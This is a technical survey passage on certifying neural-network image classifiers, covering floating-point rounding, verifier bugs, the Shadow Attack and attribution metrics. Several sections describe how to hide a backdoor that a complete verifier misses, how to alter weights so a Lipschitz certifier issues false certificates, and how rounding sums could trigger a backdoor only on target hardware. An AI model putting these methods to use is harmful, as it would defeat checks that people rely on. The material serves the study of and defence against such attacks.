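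One finding in CTBench may be evidence for a cap. On MNIST at a radius of 0.1, six networks, each trained with a different certified training method, all failed to get a certificate on the same 93 test images. If the failures were independent, there would be almost no images on which all six failed. Mao and colleagues infer that some images are intrinsically hard, and they saw the same pattern on other datasets. But all six methods train on IBP's bounds, so the images may be hard only for networks trained that way. Running a Lipschitz network such as SortNet on the same images would help to tell the two explanations apart.

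## What can still go wrong when the proof succeeds?

A "verified" label can mislead in two ways. The proof may not hold for the program that runs, because of rounding or a bug in the verifier. Or the proof may be correct but too narrow to rule out errors that the classifier's users care about.

### Rounding

Most verifiers reason about real numbers, which have unlimited precision. Computers run networks in floating point, which keeps about 16 significant decimal digits in its 64-bit format and about seven in its 32-bit format. Every operation rounds its result, so the order of operations can change the answer. In 64-bit arithmetic,

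10²⁰ + 2020 − 10²⁰ = 0, but 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ + 2020 = 2020,

because 10²⁰ + 2020 has more digits than the format can hold.

Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, used this effect against MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues. They built a small network in which one unit adds a huge number ω, its negative −ω and 1. The network adds the 1 last and gets 1. The verifier's solver adds in a different order and gets 0, so it treats the unit as permanently off. The verifier reported that no counterexample existed, although the network gives part of the input range the other label. This happened in all 8,500 settings they tried, with each of three solvers.

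A weight of 2⁵⁴ is easy to spot, but the same factor can be spread over many layers, for example as twenty weights of about 6.5 or fifty of about 2.1. At least 92% of the networks disguised this way still fooled the verifier with all three solvers.

They then hid the unit in an MNIST classifier as a backdoor. The top left pixel is black in every MNIST image. If its value rises above 0.05, the network adds one to the digit it predicts. Each test image therefore has a counterexample well within a radius of 0.1, and the true adversarial error is 100%. MIPVerify reported 4.38%, the same as for the original network.

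Zombori and colleagues also propose a defence that randomly changes every weight by up to one part in a billion. This does not affect accuracy, but it stops the huge weights from cancelling. About half the time, it disables the backdoor for good. In a case where the backdoor survived, the verifier detected it for 98.3% of the test images. The researchers expect other numerical attacks to be possible and conclude that a reliable verifier has to model how the network is computed, including the order of its additions.

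Rounding can also produce a false proof when nobody has tampered with the network. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for images whose nearest counterexample lies almost exactly at distance ε, where a tiny error can change the result. They adjusted the brightness of photographs and found some for which MIPVerify gave false proofs for robustly trained networks.

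Moving a network to another machine can also change its answers. Slides by Continental (2026), the car-parts company, give two sums that detect where a network is running. The first, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, equals 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. The second adds 1, 1 and 2⁵³ in 64-bit arithmetic, which gives 2⁵³ + 2 when the ones are added first but 2⁵³ when the sum starts with 2⁵³. This order can differ between a CPU and a GPU. An attacker could use either sum to trigger a backdoor only on the customer's hardware. The slides list as upcoming work a verifier designed to handle these differences in order.

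### Rounding and Lipschitz certificates

A Lipschitz certificate usually understates robustness because its constant L must hold for the worst pair of inputs anywhere. That slack might offset rounding errors. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tested this on the certifier of Tobler and colleagues with their MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, which run in 32-bit arithmetic.

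False certificates exist for all three networks, but the ones Murray found for the unmodified networks have radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, far too small to matter. At the usual ℓ₂ radii (0.3, 0.25 and 0.141), an attack found no counterexample to any test-image certificate.

The result changes if an attacker controls the weights. Murray added a constant of between one and four million to every unit in the last hidden layer, and subtracted its effect in the output layer. In real arithmetic the two changes almost exactly cancel, and a constant has no effect on L, so the certifier's results hardly change. But neighbouring 32-bit numbers near four million are 0.25 apart, so rounding can obscure small differences between the scores. The modified networks lost less than two points of accuracy. The attack then found counterexamples to 24 certificates on MNIST, 204 on FashionMNIST and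 370 on CIFAR-10 (7.9% of the certificates for that network).

Murray's remedy is a stricter check. For each rival class, the lead m(x) has to satisfy

m(x) > Lε + E,

where E bounds the total effect of rounding on the lead, both at the image and anywhere in its ball. Running the network once in 64-bit arithmetic and measuring its values gives a tighter E. The table shows certified accuracy with and without this extra term.

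| Network, ℓ₂ radius | Rounding ignored | Worst-case E | E from measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| FashionMNIST, 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

The attack broke none of the certificates on CIFAR-10, so the large loss there does not show that rounding breaks half of them. The bound on rounding grows with the size of the inputs, and CIFAR-10 inputs are very large compared with the permitted change. A network of the same design for handwritten characters lost less than a point. The loss disappears on every network in 64-bit arithmetic, which may be the simplest solution where speed allows. The method certifies nothing in 16-bit arithmetic.

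Verifiers that track rounding through every layer can lose even more certified accuracy. Murray tested GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly for GPUs, on the same CIFAR-10 network at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.00254. Its certified accuracy fell from 41.26% to 3.00% with only part of the rounding counted.

Murray says that α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and nnenum all assume real arithmetic, both for the network and for their own calculations. Certified accuracies from these tools therefore depend on an assumption nobody has checked for the networks in question. In networks nobody has tampered with, the effect is probably limited to a few borderline images.

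### Wrong results in the 2026 competition

Verifiers also have ordinary bugs. Ladner and colleagues list the results that were incorrect or lacked a required counterexample in the main track of VNN-COMP 2026:

| Tool | Incorrect, or counterexample missing | Instances decided |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 254 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 2,637 |
| nnenum | 58 | 1,378 |
| SuperSimple | 14 | 1,551 |
| ACT | 10 | 1,558 |
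| SobolBox | 2 | 559 |
| CORA | 1 | 1,776 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 3,164 |

The other five tools, including Vibecheck and PyRAT, had none. The first column combines serious and less serious faults. A false "verified" verdict could lead someone to trust an unsafe network, whereas a missing or invalid counterexample mostly wastes the user's time. The published counts don't show how many of the 94 results for NeuralSAT or the 58 for nnenum were false proofs. Agate's developer, David Shriver, attributes part of its poor result to a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples.

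A tool with few recorded false proofs may still be unsound. SobolBox samples a network's outputs, searches for their extremes, and returns "verified" if the extremes it finds don't violate the property. Its developer, Sarthak Das, calls these verdicts "high-confidence but unsound". The organisers nevertheless credited SobolBox with 204 proofs and recorded at most two false ones.

Two benchmarks include cases with known answers, so they can reveal a false proof without a counterexample from a rival tool. SAT ReLU, the benchmark of logic puzzles encoded as networks, has 50 puzzles with a solution and 50 without. A "verified" verdict on any solvable puzzle is therefore wrong. SoundnessBench, from the α,β-CROWN team, has 60 instances on two simple networks. In some of them, the designers planted a counterexample that is hard to find with attacks such as PGD. A tool that labels a case safe because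 its attack failed will give wrong answers here. Even a perfect score on both benchmarks is little evidence that a tool correctly handles operations they don't contain, such as those in vision transformers.

The organisers also changed how they check counterexamples. Earlier competitions allowed a small numerical tolerance at the edge of the permitted set. For example, the one-input network with margin |x| − 0.1 is robust on the ball from 0.11 to 0.51, where its lowest margin is 0.01. With an exaggerated tolerance of 0.02, a tool could submit x = 0.095, where the margin is −0.005. The organisers would have had to accept both this counterexample and another tool's correct proof.

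The 2026 rules remove this tolerance. The organisers run the network on the submitted input with a fixed version of a standard program, and the output must violate the property exactly to count as evidence against another tool's proof. The tool that submitted the input still gets its points if the output misses by no more than 10⁻⁴, because two programs can round the same calculation differently. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the standard program also rounds, so no rule can settle every borderline case.

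### Checkable proofs and verified certifiers

A proof would be as easy to trust as a counterexample if the verifier also output evidence that a much simpler program could check. For the one-input network with margin 2·ReLU(x) − x + 0.5, the slope 1/2 is enough. A checker can use it to compute the lower bound of 0.5 in a few operations, without repeating the search for a good slope.

For branch and bound, the evidence has to include every case, with its slopes and penalty terms, so it grows with the number of cases. The checker confirms that the cases cover the whole ball and recomputes each final bound, ideally in exact arithmetic, to confirm that it is positive. Several groups, including NeuralSAT's developers, are working on such proofs, and Ladner and colleagues describe requiring such proofs in the competition as a long-term goal. A checked proof would rule out most bugs in the verifier,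 but it would still describe the network in real-number arithmetic unless it also modelled the network's rounding.

The other remedy is to prove that the certifier itself is correct, as Tobler and colleagues did. They first examined a Lipschitz certifier by Leino and colleagues and found two bugs. One made the computed Lipschitz constants far too small for networks with small weights. To exploit it, they took an ordinary MNIST network and repeatedly halved the weights of one layer while doubling those of the next, which leaves the network's answers unchanged. The faulty program then reported 98.42% certified accuracy at an ℓ₂ radius of 1.58, but attacks found counterexamples for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images. The other bug made the program certify an input whose ten scores were all equal, at any requested radius.

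Tobler and colleagues wrote their replacement in Dafny, a programming language whose tools check a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification. The guarantee still relies on the specification and Dafny itself being correct, and on a few standard mathematical facts that they assumed without proof. They cite an estimate that verifying a program takes about ten times as much effort as writing it.

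Their certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks without constant terms. For CIFAR-10, it needed hours of computation in exact fractions before it could certify anything, though each certificate then takes about 8 milliseconds. The CIFAR-10 network has a clean accuracy of 57.7% and a certified accuracy of 35.95% at an ℓ₂ radius of 0.141. Leino and colleagues' program certifies only 0.22 points more for the same network, so exact arithmetic barely lowers certified accuracy. The restriction to simple networks lowers it much more, since the best networks without a verified certifier reach 78.1% at the same radius.

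Murray found false certificates from this certifier. Its code is verified and its proof is correct, but the proof assumes that the network runs in real arithmetic. The stricter test allows for the network's rounding. Murray used a proof assistant to check the theory behind that test, and cut the preparation for CIFAR-10 from tens of hours to 19.5 seconds by using 64-bit numbers with tracked errors. But the program that applies the test is unverified Python, so neither certifier combines verified code with an allowance for rounding.

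### New photographs and stable errors

Even correct proofs cover only the balls around the test images, and a new photograph will nearly always lie outside all of them. Apart from sampling error, certified accuracy is a useful guide to new photographs only if they resemble the test set, and photographs from a different camera or season may not.

A fast certifier can avoid part of this problem by checking each new photograph as it arrives. But nobody knows the correct label at that point, so the certificate can only guarantee that the answer is stable. In Murray's results for the CIFAR-10 network of Tobler and colleagues, the certifier issues certificates for 46.12% of the test images when rounding is ignored, but only 35.95% are both certified and correctly classified. The other 10.17% are certified but misclassified, so more than one certificate in five is for a wrong answer.

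The network's answers are right 78% of the time when certified and 40% when not, so certification is a reasonable sign of confidence on ordinary photographs. This may not hold for photographs that someone has chosen or altered.

### The Shadow Attack

*Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) showed that an attacker can deliberately obtain certificates for wrong answers. Its Shadow Attack changes an image by much more than the certified radius but keeps the change smooth, so the result still looks like a natural photograph. For example, a uniform brightness change of 0.05 has an ℓ₂ size of 2.8 on a CIFAR-10 image, far larger than the radius of most smoothing certificates.

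For each wrong class, the attack looks for the change δ that minimises

L(x + δ) + λ₁C(δ) + λ₂TV(δ) + λ₃D(δ).

The first term, L, is low when the classifier gives the wrong class with a strong certificate. C penalises large changes in overall colour, TV penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, and D penalises different changes to red, green and blue. The λs weight these penalties. L is the average loss over 400 noisy copies of the image when the attack targets randomised smoothing. When it targets a network trained with CROWN-IBP, L comes from the bounds that the certifier computes.

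The table gives average results for two groups of CROWN-IBP networks on CIFAR-10. They follow from the error rates that Ghiasi and colleagues report.

| Networks | Original photographs: right answer, certified | Altered photographs: wrong answer, certified |
|---|---|---|
| 9 small, 2/255 | 42.45% | 46.11% |
| 8 large, 2/255 | 46.10% | 50.23% |
| 9 small, 8/255 | 27.85% | 33.06% |
| 8 large, 8/255 | 28.83% | 32.68% |

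In every row, the altered photographs get a certificate for a wrong answer more often than the originals get one for the right answer. At 2/255, the paper's text gives the attack's success rate as roughly 15%, but its table shows about half. The text and the table agree at 8/255.

On CIFAR-10 classifiers with randomised smoothing, the altered images also had larger certified radii on average than the originals. With noise of σ = 0.5, for example, the mean radius rose from 0.47 to 0.65. When the attack could change each colour separately, it succeeded on every image for which the classifier gave an answer. On ImageNet, the altered images had smaller radii than the originals at the two higher noise levels, although the attack tried only ten wrong classes there.

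These certificates are all correct. Each guarantees that the classifier gives the same answer throughout the ball around the altered image, but the original photograph lies outside that ball. A certificate is therefore not evidence that nobody has tampered with the picture. A system that accepted certified answers and sent the rest to a person would let these attacks through. Ghiasi and colleagues did not test the pictures on viewers, so the evidence that they look natural is limited to the penalties and the printed examples.

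### When the right answer changes inside the ball

A robustness proof can guarantee an error when the ball it covers includes changes large enough to alter what the picture shows. The classifier has to keep its original answer for the altered picture, and that answer is now wrong. In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated this on MNIST. They made small changes to handwritten digits that led people to read a different digit, while networks proven robust to those changes kept their original answer.

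It is unclear how often this happens on CIFAR-10 at the usual radii, but counterexamples provide related evidence. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (2025), Afzal, Gupta and colleagues asked how many of α,β-CROWN's counterexamples are images for which the network's new label is reasonable. They ran the verifier on 1,000 random CIFAR-10 images for each of three networks, at a radius of 0.03. They counted a label as reasonable if at least four of thirteen other classifiers chose it.

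Afzal and colleagues report that 1.95% of the counterexamples were false positives in this sense. That figure matches the first of their three networks (12 of 615), but their counts for all three networks give 3.4% (75 of 2,231). When they inspected the first network's 615 counterexamples by eye, they disagreed with the judges on 31 and counted 35 false positives (5.7%). The same kind of inspection on an MNIST network found 79 false positives out of 695 (11.4%). The rate is probably higher there because handwritten digits are more often ambiguous.

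Most counterexamples on CIFAR-10 at about 8/255 are therefore real errors. But the study does not count how many proofs cover doubtful pictures, and that number could be higher or lower than its count of doubtful counterexamples. A proof doesn't identify which pictures in the ball a person would label differently, so finding them takes a separate search and human judges.

Afzal and colleagues also tried a looser property. If the judges accept both "1" and "7" for the original digit, the verifier looks only for a changed picture that the network labels as neither. On the MNIST network that they inspected by hand, this reduced false positives to 3.2% and raised the number of proofs from 294 to 307. However, a proof of this property no longer guarantees a single answer, and its value depends on the judges.

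### Haze, blur and camera movement

Many changes that matter in practice are far larger than 8/255 in each pixel but much simpler than arbitrary noise. A uniform white haze of strength t turns each pixel value xᵢ into

x′ᵢ = (1 − t)xᵢ + t.

When the haze level t is 0.3, a black pixel rises from 0 to 0.3. An ℓ∞ ball around the original photograph would need a radius of 0.3 to contain this hazy picture, which is large enough to contain real photographs of other classes. The hazy pictures form only a straight line from the original photograph towards white. A verifier can treat the haze formula as an extra first layer whose single input is t, and then apply any of the usual methods. It can also split the range of t into smaller intervals, which would be impractical for 3,072 separate pixel ranges.

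Other changes fit the same pattern:

- A change of contrast moves each value away from or towards mid-grey, x′ᵢ = 0.5 + (1 + t)(xᵢ − 0.5). Values outside the range from 0 to 1 need clipping, which two ReLUs can do exactly: ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1).
- A blur can mix the photograph with a blurred copy b, x′ᵢ = (1 − t)xᵢ + tbᵢ. Changing the width of the blur instead gives a curve, which the verifier has to enclose in a relaxation.

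A proof for haze up to t = 0.3 guarantees that the image gets the right label at every haze level in that range. It doesn't cover haze combined with blur or a little pixel noise unless the verifier includes those as further inputs. Real fog also gets thicker with distance, so it doesn't follow the haze formula exactly. Such proofs also wouldn't stop the Shadow Attack, because its smooth changes can take thousands of independent shapes.

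When a change to an image has no simple formula, researchers can train a second network, called a generator, to produce the altered pictures, and then verify it together with the classifier. One VNN-COMP benchmark does this for shear, a slanting distortion, on MNIST. The combined network takes the original picture's 784 pixel values and a short list of numbers that controls the distortion. The verifier fixes the pixel values and lets the other numbers vary within a ball, so a proof covers every picture the generator produces from that ball. If the generator draws some slanted digits badly or never produces them, the proof doesn't cover the real versions of those digits.

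Another benchmark, MetaRoom, covers small movements of a robot's camera indoors. Its designers computed how the picture changes as the camera moves, recorded the lowest and highest value of each pixel, and let the pixels vary independently within those limits. This method needs no generator, but it ignores how the pixels change together, so the verifier also has to check many pictures that no camera position could produce. The benchmark therefore uses tiny movements, such as a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or backwards, or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees.

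## Do interpretability metrics agree with verification?

A robustness proof covers a classifier's label but not the reasons for it. In TriGuard, Mahato and colleagues therefore report two attribution measurements alongside the verification verdicts, and conclude that a model can pass verification while its explanations are unstable. A network with one input is enough to prove that this can happen. But TriGuard's figures are too few and too inconsistent to show how often it happens, or whether attribution measurements tend to agree with verification. Better evidence comes from comparing the attributions of robust and ordinary networks, and from explanations that a verifier computes.

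### Integrated gradients

The simplest attribution is a saliency map, which is the gradient of the class score with respect to each pixel value. It describes only the immediate surroundings of the image. Integrated gradients, the method TriGuard uses, averages the gradient along a straight path from a reference image b, such as an all-black picture, to the image x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × (average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the path from b to x).

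A program approximates the average from the gradients at m evenly spaced points. The results add up to f(x) − f(b), the difference in score between the two images, so the method divides that difference among the pixel values.

If an image has two pixels, (0.8, 0.4), and the score is 2x₁ + x₂, the gradient is (2, 1) everywhere. The attributions are 1.6 and 0.4 with a black reference, but 0.4 and −0.2 with a blurred copy in which both pixels equal 0.6. The second pixel now counts against the class, although neither the network nor the image has changed, because the attributions explain the difference in score between the image and the chosen reference.

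*Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (Wang, Fredrikson and Datta, 2021) shows the same effect in photographs of dogs. More of the dog's pixels receive attributions when the reference image is the opposite colour to the dog, and more of the attribution goes to the background when the reference image is the same colour as the dog.

### Entropy and drift

Attribution entropy measures how widely the attributions spread over the image. It first turns them into shares that add up to 1:

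pᵢ = |IGᵢ| / Σ |IGⱼ|, H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

H is 0 when one pixel value has all the attribution and reaches its maximum, ln n, when all n values have equal shares. In the two-pixel example, the shares with a black reference are 0.8 and 0.2, so H is 0.50 out of a possible 0.69. With the blurred reference, H is 0.64. Mahato and colleagues treat low-entropy attributions as potentially easier to interpret, but a network that relies on one irrelevant corner of the picture would also have low entropy.

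Attribution drift is the distance between two sets of attributions for the same image:

drift = ‖a⁽¹⁾ − a⁽²⁾‖₂,

where a⁽¹⁾ uses a black reference and a⁽²⁾ a blurred one. In the example the attributions differ by 1.2 and 0.6, so the drift is 1.34. Yet this network has the same gradient at every image, and no network could use its pixels more consistently.

TriGuard describes drift as a comparison of "two semantically equivalent inputs", but the formula keeps the classifier's input fixed and changes only the reference image. Drift therefore does not measure whether the attributions would stay similar after a small change to the input image, which is the property most like robustness. The paper shows attribution maps of a "7" before and after an attack, but the drift score does not use them.

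Drift also depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling all ten scores leaves every label and every robustness verdict unchanged, but it doubles the drift if f is the raw score. Part of any difference in drift between two architectures may therefore come from scale. Entropy avoids this problem because it uses shares, which don't change with scale.

### Insertion and deletion

The deletion test asks whether the pixels with high attributions really matter to the network. It removes pixels in order of attribution, highest first, and records the probability P that the network assigns to the original class. The insertion test starts from an empty picture and adds the pixels back in the same order. With K steps, the areas under the two curves are roughly

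deletion = (1/K) Σ P(image without its top k/K pixels),

insertion = (1/K) Σ P(only the top k/K pixels),

with k running from 1 to K. A good ordering gives a low deletion area and a high insertion area.

Mahato and colleagues used both tests to compare integrated gradients with SmoothGrad², which averages squared gradients over many noisy copies of the image. These are the results on CIFAR-10:

| Network | Deletion, integrated gradients | Deletion, SmoothGrad² | Insertion, integrated gradients | Insertion, SmoothGrad² |
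|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleCNN | 0.392 | 0.411 | 0.812 | 0.826 |
| ResNet50 | 0.376 | 0.348 | 0.602 | 0.584 |

For each network in the table, SmoothGrad² does better on one test and worse on the other, which contradicts the claim in the paper's text that it consistently does better on both. SimpleCNN's results on MNIST and FashionMNIST are split in the same way. The paper also gives no result for pixels removed in random order, so a reader cannot tell how much either method improves on chance.

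Deletion tests use images far outside the set a verifier covers. Blacking out a pixel value of 0.8 changes it by 0.8, about 25 times as much as a perturbation ball of radius 8/255 allows. An attribution map can therefore score well on deletion without showing how the network behaves inside the ball.

### TriGuard's entropy figures

Mahato and colleagues found higher entropy on CIFAR-10 than on the other datasets and attribute it to the complexity of the photographs. Some of the difference comes from image size. The table shows averages over the five regularised models on each dataset, assuming the images kept their native size.

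| | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average entropy | 4.42 | 5.69 | 7.35 |
| Highest possible entropy | 6.66 | 6.66 | 8.03 |
| Number of equally weighted values with the same entropy | 83 | 297 | 1,558 |

The maximum is ln 784 for the grey-scale images and ln 3,072 for CIFAR-10. These differ by 1.37, almost half the 2.93 gap between MNIST and CIFAR-10. Black backgrounds probably account for some of the rest. With a black reference, xᵢ − bᵢ is zero for a black pixel, so that pixel gets no attribution regardless of the network. The maximum for a digit with 150 pixels of ink would therefore be ln 150, or 5.01.

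Attribution entropy barely distinguishes the five CIFAR-10 models, which all lie between 7.27 and 7.40. Attributions drawn at random from a normal distribution would have an entropy of about 7.75, so by this measure the models' attributions are not far from noise.

### Correlations across fifteen models

TriGuard bases its case that attributions add something to robustness tests largely on three correlations across its 15 regularised models. The correlation is −0.22 between entropy and drift, −0.45 between entropy and "Adv Error", and 0.00 between drift and "Adv Error". Mahato and colleagues interpret the zero correlation as evidence that drift and adversarial error give "orthogonal insights".

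Fifteen models are too few to support any of these conclusions. If entropy and the error column were unrelated, a correlation at least as strong as −0.45 would occur about 9% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from −0.78 to 0.08. The interval for the correlation of 0.00 between drift and error runs from −0.51 to 0.51, so the two could still be moderately related in either direction.

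Pooling the three datasets would also produce a negative correlation even if entropy were unrelated to error within each dataset, because CIFAR-10 has the highest entropy and the lowest values in the error column, and MNIST has the reverse. The correlations within the datasets are −0.31 on MNIST, −0.50 on FashionMNIST and +0.54 on CIFAR-10, each from only five models. Subtracting each dataset's averages before combining the models leaves a correlation of −0.28, and chance alone would produce one at least this strong more than a third of the time.

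Even the sign of the correlation is uncertain. The "Adv Error" column probably contains accuracy under attack, in which case the correlation between entropy and actual error is +0.45. More widely spread attributions would then go with less robustness, whereas taking the column label literally gives the opposite result.

### Drift beside the verdicts

The paper gives no correlation between drift and its verification columns, but its tables allow a direct comparison. For CIFAR-10 the drift scores are:

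| Training | Models with a FormalVerif tick | Models with a cross |
|---|---|---|
| With entropy regularisation | 0.42, 0.99 | 1.96, 2.30, 4.13 |
| Without it | 0.99, 1.75 | 0.25, 0.82 |

With regularisation, every ticked model has less drift than every model with a cross; without it, the order is reversed. With groups this small, a separation this clean, in either direction, would occur by chance about one time in five for the upper row and one in three for the lower. The only model that passed CROWN-IBP, SimpleCNN on MNIST, has the highest entropy of the five regularised MNIST models. One model cannot establish a pattern, but this result does not support using low entropy as a sign of verifiability.

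Mahato and colleagues trained 12 combinations of architecture and dataset both with and without entropy regularisation. Drift was lower with regularisation in six combinations and higher in the other six, including three of the four on CIFAR-10, although they also report that regularisation reduces drift.

In their main example, SimpleCNN on MNIST, drift falls from 16.64 to 1.73 as the regularisation gets stronger. But another table lists the unregularised network's drift as 2.93. The main results use a setting with a drift of 2.48, which is 85% below 16.64 but only 15% below 2.93. If 16.64 and 2.93 come from two training runs of the same network, the difference between runs is larger than nearly every difference between models that the paper discusses.

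The effect on entropy is just as unclear. The added loss term is the entropy of the loss gradient, so training should make that gradient sparser. In the SimpleCNN experiment, however, the entropy of the attributions rises from 4.47 to 5.29 as the term's weight increases. The paper calls the resulting maps sparser in one place and "more dispersed" in another. The loss gradient could become sparser while the attributions become more dispersed, because the metric uses integrated gradients of a score rather than the loss gradient. A sign error in the training code would also produce the rise.

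### Stable answers with unstable explanations

Robust answers and stable explanations are logically independent. A network with margin 2·ReLU(x) − x + 0.5, which equals |x| + 0.5, is robust on the whole interval from −1 to 1. But its gradient is −1 when x is negative and +1 when x is positive, so moving the input from −0.01 to 0.01 reverses the saliency map even though the margin never falls below 0.5. A network with margin x + 0.01 has a stable explanation but is not robust near x = 0. Its gradient is 1 everywhere, yet lowering x from 0 to −0.02 makes its answer wrong.

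Attackers can exploit this in real classifiers. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (Levine, Singla and Feizi, 2019) describes attacks by Ghorbani and colleagues in which small perturbations greatly distorted the saliency map without changing the label. A proof that the label is constant throughout the ball does not rule out such an attack. Levine and colleagues also observed that standard adversarial training did not make the maps robust. Wang and colleagues, however, cite work that found a close link between robust predictions and robust attributions, so the effect of training probably depends on the method and on how researchers measure the change.

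It is possible to certify the attributions themselves. Levine and colleagues do this by applying randomised smoothing to a saliency map. Their program makes many noisy copies of the image, marks a fixed fraction of the pixels in each copy (those with the largest gradients), and gives each pixel a score h equal to the share of copies in which it was marked. The aim is to guarantee that at least i of the K highest-scoring pixels stay among the top K after any change of ℓ₂ size up to ρ. If h₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th highest score and σ the noise level, the condition is

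Φ(Φ⁻¹(h₍ᵢ₎) − 2ρ/σ) ≥ h₍₂ₖ₋ᵢ₎,

where the index on the right is 2K − i and Φ again refers to the bell curve. With ρ = 0.03 and σ = 0.2, a pixel marked in 90% of the copies is certain to stay ahead of any pixel marked in fewer than about 84%.

The index 2K − i comes from a counting argument. The condition keeps each of the i leading pixels ahead of every pixel ranked 2K − i or lower. If one of those lower-ranked pixels enters the new top K, all i leading pixels must be in it too. If none does, the new top K come from the first 2K − i − 1 pixels. Of these, K − i − 1 were outside the old top K, so at least i + 1 pixels from the old top K remain.

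The guarantee requires many noisy copies of each image and covers only small changes to it. Ordinary SmoothGrad uses about 50 copies, which on ImageNet photographs leaves a possible error of 0.395 in each score, too large for any useful certificate. Levine and colleagues used 8,192 copies to reduce the error to 0.031. Their ImageNet results use ρ = 0.03, about the ℓ₂ size of changing a single colour value in one pixel by 8/255.

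### Attributions of robust networks

Although stability and robustness can come apart, robust training does change what attributions look like. In an ordinary network, the saliency map often resembles noise. In an adversarially trained one, the outline of the object tends to appear. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, measured this resemblance as the alignment between an image and its saliency map:

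alignment = |⟨x, ∇f(x)⟩| / ‖∇f(x)‖,

where ⟨x, ∇f(x)⟩ multiplies each pixel value by its gradient and adds up the products.

For a linear classifier that assigns one of two labels to an image x by the sign of ⟨x, z⟩, alignment and robustness are equal. The score ⟨x, z⟩ has gradient z, so it changes fastest along z, by ‖z‖ per unit of ℓ₂ distance. The nearest image with a different label is therefore |⟨x, z⟩| / ‖z‖ away, which is also the alignment. In a ReLU network, the score equals ⟨x, ∇f(x)⟩ plus a term from the constants in its layers, which weakens the link between alignment and robustness.

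Etmann and colleagues tested the idea by training networks with a penalty on the size of the loss gradient. Stronger penalties gave more robust networks. The team trained 16 networks on MNIST, fine-tuned a ResNet50 on ImageNet at several penalty strengths, and attacked each one on 1,000 images. On ImageNet, the median alignment rose steadily with the median distance to an adversarial example. On MNIST, it rose and then levelled off.

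The result was different for individual images. On MNIST, images with higher alignment were also more robust, but on ImageNet, alignment and robustness had no visible correlation in any of the networks. So on photographs, alignment helped to compare networks but did not help predict which images a network would get wrong under attack. Alignment therefore cannot replace a verifier, which decides one image at a time.

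Alignment is also only a rough measure of whether a person can interpret the map. Etmann and colleagues point out that a black pixel contributes nothing to ⟨x, ∇f(x)⟩, even if the network relies on that pixel being black. Shifting or rescaling the pixel values changes the alignment.

Wang and colleagues proposed a geometric explanation and tested it on CIFAR-10. A classifier divides the space of images into regions, one or more per class. The most direct path from an image across the nearest border shows which changes to the image would change its predicted class. In an ordinary network, the gradient at the image may point in a different direction, because the border can bend sharply. Robust networks have smoother borders, so the gradient at the image should be closer to the gradient at the border.

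They compared the two gradients for 5,000 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images, using attacks to find a nearby decision boundary. The average distance between the gradients was about 60 for an ordinary ResNet50 and 1.23 for an adversarially trained one. A distance of 60 means the gradients were not scaled to length 1, because two vectors of that length are at most 2 apart. Robust networks usually have smaller gradients, which would reduce the distance even if the directions agreed no better. The drop therefore overstates how much the agreement in direction improved, by an unknown amount.

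Wang and colleagues also measured the share of attribution that falls inside a box drawn around the object, a measure that does not depend on the gradient's size. On 1,500 ImageNet photographs, this share rose from 0.50 to 0.65 for integrated gradients and from 0.47 to 0.60 for saliency maps when the network was adversarially trained. A simpler comparison of the box with the pixels that had positive attributions showed no improvement. They acknowledge that some of the boxes miss part of the object or include a lot of background.

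They also propose using an adversarial example instead of a black image as the reference for integrated gradients. The path then stays near the image and crosses only the parts of the network that separate it from the nearest other class. This removes the arbitrary choice of reference that TriGuard's drift measures, but the result depends on how close the adversarial example found by the attack is to the image.

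### Which features does a proof use?

Banerjee, Singh and Singh (2023), in *Interpreting Robustness Proofs of Deep Neural Networks*, tried to explain a proof, which covers a whole ball of images, whereas attributions usually explain one answer to one image. A verifier computes a lower and an upper bound for every unit in the last hidden layer, and they call each interval a proof feature. Their program looks for a small set of units that keeps the margin's lower bound positive with all the others disconnected.

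Suppose the margin is a − b + c − 0.3, and the verifier's intervals are 1 to 2 for a, 0 to 0.5 for b, and 0 to 0.1 for c. The lower bound is 1 − 0.5 + 0 − 0.3 = 0.2, which is positive, so the image is verified. Removing b and c gives a bound of 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, but removing only a gives −0.8, so the proof depends on a.

Disconnecting b raised the lower bound from 0.2 to 0.7 because b counted against the correct class. The proof based on the small set therefore applies to a simplified network. The set includes units that favour the correct class strongly enough for that proof, but omits those that make the original proof difficult.

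Testing every subset would take too long, so the program ranks the units by the maximum change each could make to the margin, tries to discard the lower-ranked half, and repeats this on the units still undecided. These are its results for 500 CIFAR-10 test images per network, at a radius of 0.2/255. COLT is a training method that combines adversarial examples with a verifier's bounds.

| Training | Images proved | Units in the last hidden layer | Units kept, average | Units kept, median |
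|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 255 | 100 | 10.4 | 7 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 235 | 100 | 8.0 | 3 |
| COLT | 265 | 250 | 9.1 | 4 |
| CROWN-IBP | 265 | 256 | 5.3 | 3 |

Banerjee and colleagues then mapped which pixels affect the most important unit, averaging its gradient over 100 random images from the ball. In ordinary networks, many background pixels affected the unit. Adversarial training removed some of them. CROWN-IBP training removed most of the background but also parts of the object. COLT kept more of the object while still suppressing the background. The result fits the earlier finding that certified training restricts what a network can represent and reduces its accuracy.

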